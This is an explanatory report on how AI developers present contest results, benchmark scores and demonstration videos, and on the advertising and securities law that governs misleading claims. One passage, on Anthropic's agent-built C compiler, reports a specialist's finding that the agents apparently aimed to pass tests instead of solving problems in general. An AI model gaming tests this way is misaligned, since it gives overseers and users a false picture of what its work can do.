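At the 2025 Olympiad, held in Australia in July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Five students scored 42 (Himalaya Times, 2025). Both companies said their systems had read the official problems and written proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits, two sessions of four and a half hours.

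Google had entered the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with the organizers' agreement. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), the company says that the IMO coordinators who mark the students' papers graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI, which had not entered, asked three former medalists to mark each proof independently and settled each score once all three agreed.

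Some of the coordinators were unhappy with talk of official marking. In *IMO 2025*, volunteer grader sragavan99 (2025) called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two graders is very different from going through the full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes that process as involving confidential marking schemes, input from the teams' leaders and discussion among the coordinators. It also reports that company representatives went around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot. Still, the marks are probably right, since the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's 35 points and both companies published their proofs.

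It is less clear how the systems produced their answers. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's review covered the answers but did not validate the system or process that produced them. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on approaching Olympiad questions, and the model explored several approaches in parallel. OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access and used general techniques, but gave few details.

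The mathematician Terence Tao, an Olympiad gold medalist, explained how contest conditions can change the result. A team leader could give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions, or let all six students work together and submit only their best answer. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if they found nothing good. Tao said that students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. He said he would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

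*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* accepts these objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. Nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of Tao's allowances, so the systems had clearly done something remarkable. That seems right, but rivals and investors wanted to know which company was ahead, and the equal scores were almost useless for that.

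The quarrel over timing arose because only some of the companies had negotiated with the IMO. Those working with the IMO met its representatives on July 16 and agreed to announce nothing until July 28, according to Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who had been in touch with people involved. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune gives the same date. OpenAI was not at the meeting. Brown said that OpenAI had declined an invitation from the IMO about two months earlier to a version of the contest in the formal language Lean, and that the IMO had never offered it one in ordinary language.

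OpenAI announced its score on July 19. Brown said that an organizer had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. The grader sragavan99 says the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (2025) reports that one coordinator said it came before the ceremony was over and called it "rude and inappropriate". Google then obtained permission to publish on July 21, a week early, while Harmonic, a startup with its own result, kept to the original date of July 28. OpenAI's two-day lead earned it much of the attention, which a company that had kept its promise to the organizers would have had to give up.

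OpenAI had also risked very little, since it could have withheld a bad score. The coordinator pointed out that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem. Google had at least told the organizers it was taking part, but no formal rules governed AI entries.

### Programming contests and the 2026 Olympiad

OpenAI entered several programming contests in the same period. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives most of the results.

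| Contest | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic division | OpenAI | Second, behind one human |
| International Olympiad in Informatics 2025 | OpenAI | Gold level, behind five of 330 humans |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | All 12 problems, enough for first place |
| The same | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gold level, with 10 of 12 problems |
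| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, both divisions | OpenAI | First |

The two companies' results differed at the ICPC, partly because of which models OpenAI chose to enter. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reports that Google's system solved a problem that no university team solved.

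AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, invites 12 of the world's best programmers to each division of its finals. Competitors in the heuristic division try to get the best score on one open-ended task, while those in the algorithmic division look for exact solutions. OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI did not reveal which model it had entered in 2025. The model led the heuristic final for most of the ten hours but lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak.

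Although OpenAI sponsored the contest, it took more of a public risk here than at the Olympiad. The organizer's page, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), advertised a "Human vs. AI" match in advance, with an extra 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the AI and came first. The final ranking used test data that competitors had not seen during the contest. The organizers picked a heuristic problem meant to favor humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system still won easily, and Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

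Two hours into the algorithmic division, the system had failed repeatedly on two of the five problems. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the live stream that in tests on earlier contests it had usually solved everything in under an hour, and that these two problems were harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. It solved one after about three hours and the other later, and finished with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. Minaiev also said the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was releasing that week. Potential customers could therefore soon try a model similar to the one they had watched, which was not true of the 2025 Olympiad model.

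In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (a social media company known in English as RedNote), announced perfect scores at the Olympiad in Shanghai. Seven of the 666 students matched them, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The conditions were stricter than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and, by Xiaohongshu's account, could not intervene while the system worked. Xiaohongshu sent its answers to the organizers for marking. Companies could still use very different amounts of computing power within the time limit, so Tao's objection also applies to these results, though less strongly.

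### When everyone gets full marks

Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, gave the 2026 problems to four other systems. He reported 42 points each for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI, and for a system from the startup Axiom Math. His test was informal and he had an interest in one of the companies, but the result is hardly surprising. By November, Bradford (2026), a high-school student writing about the contest world, could say in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that there was a solid argument that AI had solved the IMO.

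A perfect score is now almost no evidence of which of these developers is ahead, because the leader and a company some way behind would both be expected to get one. It helps a newcomer most. Few people outside China thought of Xiaohongshu as an AI developer, but the Olympiad put it level with OpenAI for a week. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's winning model was also the lightest of a family of three, and that the company planned to release it openly. Once several systems get perfect scores, the remaining differences are size, cost and speed, which contest scoreboards don't usually record.

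A developer can win a contest without having built the best model. Between OpenAI's two appearances in the AtCoder finals, the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests against 804 people, using an agent that combined several leading models. The win was good evidence of Sakana's skill at getting strong performance from models, but some of the credit belonged to the models' developers. The 2026 finals were difficult, but OpenAI's system was the only AI entrant. The result showed convincingly that it was better than the human finalists, though Google or Anthropic might have done as well.

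Harder tests with independent examiners can still distinguish between systems for a while. A group of mathematicians set up First Proof, a series of unpublished research-level problems, in response to AI companies' growing use of advanced mathematics as a benchmark, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In June 2026, the best model solved six of the ten problems in the second batch, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026); Scientific American put the number at six or seven.

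Within four months OpenAI was publishing solutions to hundreds of open problems. Open problems have no maximum score, so a developer can keep using them however good its models become. There is also no standard set of problems, so each company decides which to attempt and when to announce its solutions. A rival that wants to compare itself has to find different problems, because the announced ones have already been solved.

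## Benchmark announcements: how a headline score is made

Unlike open problems, benchmarks let every developer test its model on the same questions. But in most launches, the developer runs the test itself and decides many details that the score does not show.

### One launch page, several sets of numbers

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with three scores: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out; and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several other figures changed within hours of publication.

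One choice is which rivals to show and how to measure them. Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% in every copy, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead doubled from about 10 points to about 20 before falling to about 15.

Another choice is which version of a model to test. On the page, OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5% on an internal version of ExploitBench. It then said it might go back to the lower figure, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy.

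OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the saved copy of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is true, but a ten-point swing is larger. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. It also quotes Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, who said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The same edits raised two of Anthropic's scores, and OpenAI later reversed some of the changes that had helped Astra, so haste seems a better explanation than a deliberate plan.

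The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right on any attempt. It scores 60% if the developer counts one attempt per question, about 85% if it answers each question 25 times and the developer takes the answer given more than half the time, and 97% if one success in four attempts is enough. All three scores are valid, but they suit different uses. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually try four times, while someone asking for tax advice will probably act on the first answer. Willison notes that Astra's score of 99.2% on a test of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) was for success "within four attempts". If the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt could have been as low as 70%.

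The developer also picks the charts. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that some of its graphs showed only OpenAI's own models. The first graph compared cost as well as skill, and it included Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting, which made OpenAI's models look like a remarkable bargain. (On most of the graphs they really were much cheaper for the same score.)

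### The best of 27

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result raises the reported score, even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 70 and the test has random noise with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of results fall between 68 and 72. A developer that tests one version will report 70 on average. A developer that tests two equally good versions and publishes the better result will report about 71.1 on average. With 27 versions the average is about 74, because the highest of 27 random draws tends to be about two standard deviations above the mean. If someone else retests the winning version, it will score 70 on average.

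The same thing happens when a developer chooses among benchmarks. Two equally good models might be compared on 20 tests with the same noise as before. If one developer publishes only the five tests on which its model did best against the other, that model will appear to lead by about 3.4 points, even though every figure in the table is accurate.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to rate each model, much as chess federations rate players from their games. A company could test several versions privately and publish the score of only the one it preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests with a smaller sample collected for the study between January and March 2025. In that sample, it counted 27 private versions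 from Meta, all just before the launch of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other developers' models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance alone could explain the 17-point gap. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

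The paper's simulation is less useful because it puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, and they acknowledge this.

The Arena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer was welcome to submit more versions. They compared the simulation to a complaint that basketball's best shooter has an unfair advantage because he scores above the league average. They also said they published scores only for the models companies released, which stopped companies from simply reporting their highest test result.

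The basketball comparison is partly right. Suppose the 27 versions in the first example differed in true skill, with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the noise. The best score would then average 75.7, and the version that earned it would have a true skill of about 72.8. Half of the gain would be real, and customers would get a better model because of the testing. The other half would be luck, which would fade as new votes came in after the release, provided the Arena stopped giving weight to the old ones. But a competitor allowed only one entry would get neither the real improvement nor the lucky boost to its score.

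The reply also depends on the company releasing the version it tested, which Meta did not do with Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it second. Meta disclosed in the small print that this was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected and should have made the customization clearer, and they changed their rules. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the interview in an account of benchmarks as a marketing tool.

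A buyer reading Meta's table would reasonably have assumed that one model could achieve all the scores in it, but if LeCun is right, no such model existed.

### The o3 that people saw and the o3 that they got

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The headline scores came from two tests that earlier models had done very poorly on.

The first was the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, tested o3 on unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

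The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that it used less computing power. The December figure fairly represented what the company could do with an expensive prototype, but it was about 34 points too high for what a customer would get. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in March 2025, the model on sale scored only 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* uses this result to argue that human-level AI was not close.

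The other test was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had reached 2%. The research group Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model in April and got about 10%. Epoch said the gap might be due to OpenAI using better supporting software or more computing, or to the different sets of problems in the two tests, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure, for less computing, that was close to Epoch's result, but people repeated the higher one.

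The score was also in doubt because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 was announced. Epoch apologized for not being more open, including to the mathematicians who had written the problems. Its lead mathematician said he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen.

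No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise, and the difference in computing power could explain most of the gap. But hardly anyone outside the two organizations knew about the promise before January 2025.

### The same model at 70% and at 100%

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. Both figures come from ARC Prize.

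ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a simple two-dimensional game without telling it the rules or the goal. The fewer actions the model needs compared with people, the higher its score. The scoring is strict enough that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would get 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them.

OpenAI investigated the setup because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, got only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to how the setup handled the model's memory. After every move, the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings. One kept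 the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard setup and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapted one. It still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", so on these games, remembering its earlier work raised the model's score far more than thinking harder about each move.

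The 99.9% was also the best of six results, one for each effort level, although this made little difference here, since the lowest was 96.7%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. The published figure matches the result at a lower effort level.

Other companies' models also score higher with adapted setups. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how they got that score from Claude Opus 5 with their open-source setup. The model had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's own test. The result is less impressive if they used the public games, which anyone can practice on. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, evidently with a setup that suits Anthropic's models, since Mowshowitz's November review gives the model's standard score as 79%.

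| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8%; 13.3% on the public games | 38.3% on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 99.95%, by Strands Agents' account |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

With adapted setups, OpenAI's November model is slightly ahead of Anthropic's. With the standard one, Anthropic's is ahead by almost nine points.

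OpenAI argues that an adapted setup shows what a model can do when people use it properly. ChatGPT and Codex already keep the model's reasoning and summarize old material, so a test that does neither measures a setup that few customers will use. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his conditions. The settings must be general, which rules out any that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Every user of the company's API must be able to turn them on, and the developer must report the settings and the cost.

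OpenAI's two settings meet those conditions, so the defense holds for the claim that a customer could get about 99.9% from Astra on games like these. It does not hold for the comparison that spread after the September launch, which set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that Sol scored in the standard setup. TNW repeated that comparison but later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

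OpenAI's earlier claim that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, has a similar problem. Sol's score came from the public games with an adapted setup, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's unpublished games with the standard setup. Under the standard setup, Sol had scored almost twice as high on the public games as on the unpublished ones, so it may not have been ahead.

ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it wants to compare models given the same minimal help, and it believes that a truly general AI should be able to manage with that. This comparison is reasonable but not quite neutral, because a setup that discards reasoning hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted results. The adapted result is more useful to a customer if the product on sale works the same way. Someone who wants to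 know which company has the better model also needs the standard result, because the adapted scores are now all close to 100%.

### Leaked questions and full marks

A benchmark loses value as it gets older. One cause is contamination, in which the test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because people discuss the questions online and developers collect much of the internet as training data. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions.

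Training on material that resembles the test can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the Arena's share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Companies with many models on the Arena also collect more of this data. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of everything users typed into the Arena.

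Keeping the questions secret helps, which is why ARC Prize holds some of its games back. But a tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers to run the model, and must then trust the developer not to keep them.

The other cause is saturation, which happened to the Olympiad once several systems could get full marks. On the original ARC-AGI, ten entries on ARC Prize's results page, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have the same score of 98.5%. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that once supplied the standard headline score, is also saturated, with several models above 90%.

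Once a test is saturated, developers move on to newer ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although MMLU was one of the tests on which the Indian models did best. It treats a missing score as often deliberate and not as a sign of weakness. It also warns that a developer may leave out a test for reasons other than saturation, such as its cost or a result that would undercut the developer's claims. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies.

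Other studies show that launch pages include little of the available evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 for the 56 benchmarks in its sample. For nine of the releases, it lists only one or two of the 56, most often MMLU or a variant. Developers that reported on social bias all used the same measure, either alone or with one other. Many of the 56 were probably too old or too specialized for a launch, so the low count does not prove that developers were hiding bad results. *GardenBench* (2026) reports that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers published.

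When several rival developers report the same benchmark, it is less likely that any one of them picked it for its own benefit. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to filter the benchmarks in the headline tables of five developers, two American and three Chinese, keeping only those that at least two of them had reported.

New tests start with low scores, which leaves room for a large improvement. The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9% within six months. New tests also have fewer results from competitors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the test when OpenAI published that score, as Willison noted, so readers could not compare the two companies' best models.

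A developer can go further and write its own test. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for mental-health chatbots, acknowledges that this can be innocent, because a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers. But when a company releases a model and a benchmark together and the model scores highest, the likely reason is that the company had the test during training and could tune the model to it. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra included a hallucination rate (the share of cases in which the model makes something up) from OpenAI's own test. Reuel and Hardy looked for the method in OpenAI's technical documentation and could not find even the number of questions. The published rate had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day, and nobody outside OpenAI could check which figure was right.

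## Launch events and demonstration videos, and the law on misleading ones

Launch videos are harder to evaluate than benchmark scores, which at least come with the name of a test. Viewers see a system do something impressive, but they have to guess what happened before filming began and between cuts.

As with public matches, the company usually picks a task it has already seen the system do well. It can then record many attempts and show the best one. If a system succeeds at a task only one time in ten, a crew that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one successful take, which will look the same as a take from a system that never fails. Editors can cut the instructions that staff gave the system along the way, or cut the pauses to hide how slow it is. Sometimes a person out of view does part of the work.

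Viewers expect some polish in a demonstration video, as they do in a car advertisement. But a video is misleading if a hidden step supplied the ability it seems to show.

### Four launches and what came out later

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. It followed a drawing from the first squiggle to a finished duck and identified a sleight-of-hand trick. Within days, Google told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. They then edited together the successful responses, according to the trade magazine Assembly.

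Google had disclosed part of this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and the description, below the "more" button, added that Google had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers. Fortune (2023) quotes a Google vice president, Sissie Hsiao, saying the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. That is a fair defense of the model's skill at interpreting pictures, but not of the live spoken conversation that made the video remarkable.

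The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, later asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and leave it viewable beside a blog post explaining how it was made. The NAD never decided whether it was misleading.

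Tesla's 2016 self-driving video showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which Tesla's system could not do at the time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). Elon Musk had promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)" (Fortune, 2023). The truth came out more than six years later, in January 2023, when Reuters found the transcript of sworn testimony that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had given in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

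Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, and drivers had taken control during test runs, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Staged 2016 Self-Driving Demo Video, Senior Engineer Testifies*. One car hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get. Tesla did not tell viewers any of this. It settled the crash lawsuit in April 2024.

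In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mingled with guests at an event near Los Angeles. The robots walked without outside control, but employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with people, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024). Guests could easily have credited the AI with conversation that people were helping with. Tesla did not advertise the remote control, though Fortune (2025) notes that a voice from at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". A year later, Musk described a clip of Optimus practicing martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", which viewers of a short clip have no good way to check.

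Apple's case concerned features that customers could not yet use. In June 2024 it previewed a version of its assistant Siri that would use the user's personal information and respond to what was on the screen. MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed* (2026) reports that Apple advertised the new Siri when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, then delayed it and withdrew the advertisements in March 2025. Apple was still working on the two main features in February 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic* (2026).

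### A browser and a compiler

Outsiders can check a demonstration much faster when the developer publishes the code. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced that a swarm of agents had spent nearly a week writing more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Two days later, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported getting 34 errors when trying to build the browser from the code. The programmer also checked the 100 most recent saved versions, and none built cleanly. Cursor never stated in its post that the browser worked, but according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, the company's chief executive, Michael Truell, had written that it "kind of works".

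Cursor then added instructions, and Willison got the browser running (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and Willison's site mostly correctly, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Truell's claim that the browser "kind of works" was therefore about right, though outsiders could not confirm it when he wrote it.

The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" is less well supported. A forum commenter, nindalf, quoted Truell describing a from-scratch rendering engine and a custom system for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. The project's files, however, listed existing components for reading web pages and running JavaScript. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the engineer behind the project explains that the agents had picked almost all of these components themselves,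 and that one agent had switched JavaScript off. nindalf went too far in dismissing the browser as an existing one "with extra steps", because the display faults Willison reported are not what an existing engine would produce, and the agents evidently wrote a lot of new code around the borrowed parts.

Lin also said that the team had tolerated small, temporary errors because requiring every version to work would have slowed some 2,000 agents. That explains many of the broken versions, but not why Cursor announced the browser before providing one that outsiders could run. Lin's team never intended the browser for everyday use. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated its code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees.

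Anthropic was more forthcoming about its own February demonstration, a C compiler, which translates code written in the C programming language into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Carlini also wrote that the compiler produced slow programs and relied on GCC, the standard human-written compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The demonstration video used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

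Outside tests mostly matched that description. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) reports that the compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a version of Linux without an error, but that joining the compiled files failed with 40,784 errors. This may have happened because the test used more of the compiler's own tools than Anthropic's video did. A database program built with the compiler gave correct answers but took over two hours on a benchmark that the GCC build finished in ten seconds, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. The simplest example in Anthropic's instructions also failed on fresh copies of two popular versions of Linux.

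Two compiler specialists read the code. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, called the compiler "real progress" and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but found signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than solve problems in general. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found the code surprisingly well organized, but its main criticism was that the compiler accepted many programs it should have rejected. A video of a successful build cannot show this fault, because finding it requires giving the compiler invalid programs.

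### Deception and showmanship

Misleading launch events and demonstration videos mostly fall under ordinary advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It considers the overall impression, so a company that sells a product with a misleading video can be liable even if it never put the false claim into words.

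Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is lawful because courts assume that sensible buyers ignore it. "The world's most capable model" is probably puffery, but an accuracy rate is a factual claim that someone can test. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a survey by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes cases in which the FTC challenged such factual claims.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
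|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Its AI scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Evolv lacked support for the claim, and had helped design a "third-party" test and removed bad results from the report | November 2024: Evolv had to let customers cancel contracts |
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot works at the level of a human lawyer | No lawyers had tested its quality | February 2025: $193,000 and notices to subscribers |
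| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is over 98% accurate | Testing showed 53% | April 2025: proposed order against accuracy claims without evidence |
| Growth Cave | Its software automates nearly all the work of running an online course | Users did most of the work by hand | January 2026: judgment of nearly $50 million |
| Air AI | Its product can replace customer-service staff and earn small businesses large sums | The claims were false, and some customers lost up to $250,000 | March 2026: $18 million judgment and a ban on marketing business opportunities |

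None of these companies develops a leading model. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after finding that its original complaint did not meet its standards.

The NAD has less power but has looked at bigger companies. In April 2025 it objected to Apple's "Available Now" banner, which appeared above several features that Apple had not yet released, including the new Siri. It found that footnotes did not correct the impression that the features were available, and Apple took down a related video. Companies can ignore the NAD's recommendations, but customers suing Apple over Siri quoted the NAD's findings in their complaint.

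Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle that suit, *Landsheft v. Apple*, without admitting wrongdoing. A survey for the plaintiffs estimated that the Siri advertising had raised what people would pay by 5.5%, or about $61 on an average phone and $2.26 billion across some 37 million phones. If the estimate is right, Apple is paying back about 11% of what the advertising brought in, which is a poor deterrent. Apple argued that people buy iPhones for many other reasons and that any harm disappears once the promised features arrive. Because of the settlement, no court will rule on either argument in this case.

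A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets a standard payment of $25 per phone, with a maximum of $95, and makes no finding about whether Apple did anything wrong. The fund can pay $25 for at most 27% of the phones, and fewer after lawyers' fees, so the plan relies on most owners not claiming. The final hearing is on September 29, 2027.

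### Why a listing makes a false claim more expensive

Securities law protects investors, and it applies to private companies too. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI, and obtained $400,000 in penalties. Both had told clients they used AI that they were not really using, a cruder falsehood than anything in the Gemini video.

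A stock exchange listing mainly changes who can sue and for how much. A private company has a limited number of investors, who usually have to show that they personally relied on what it told them. For a listed company, US courts generally presume that anyone who buys shares at the market price has relied on the company's public statements, because the price reflects them. Thousands of people who never watched a launch event can then sue together over it. They can also use the share price to measure their losses, and a single mistake can be enough to lower it. In 2023, Alphabet's shares fell because of a factual error in an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot.

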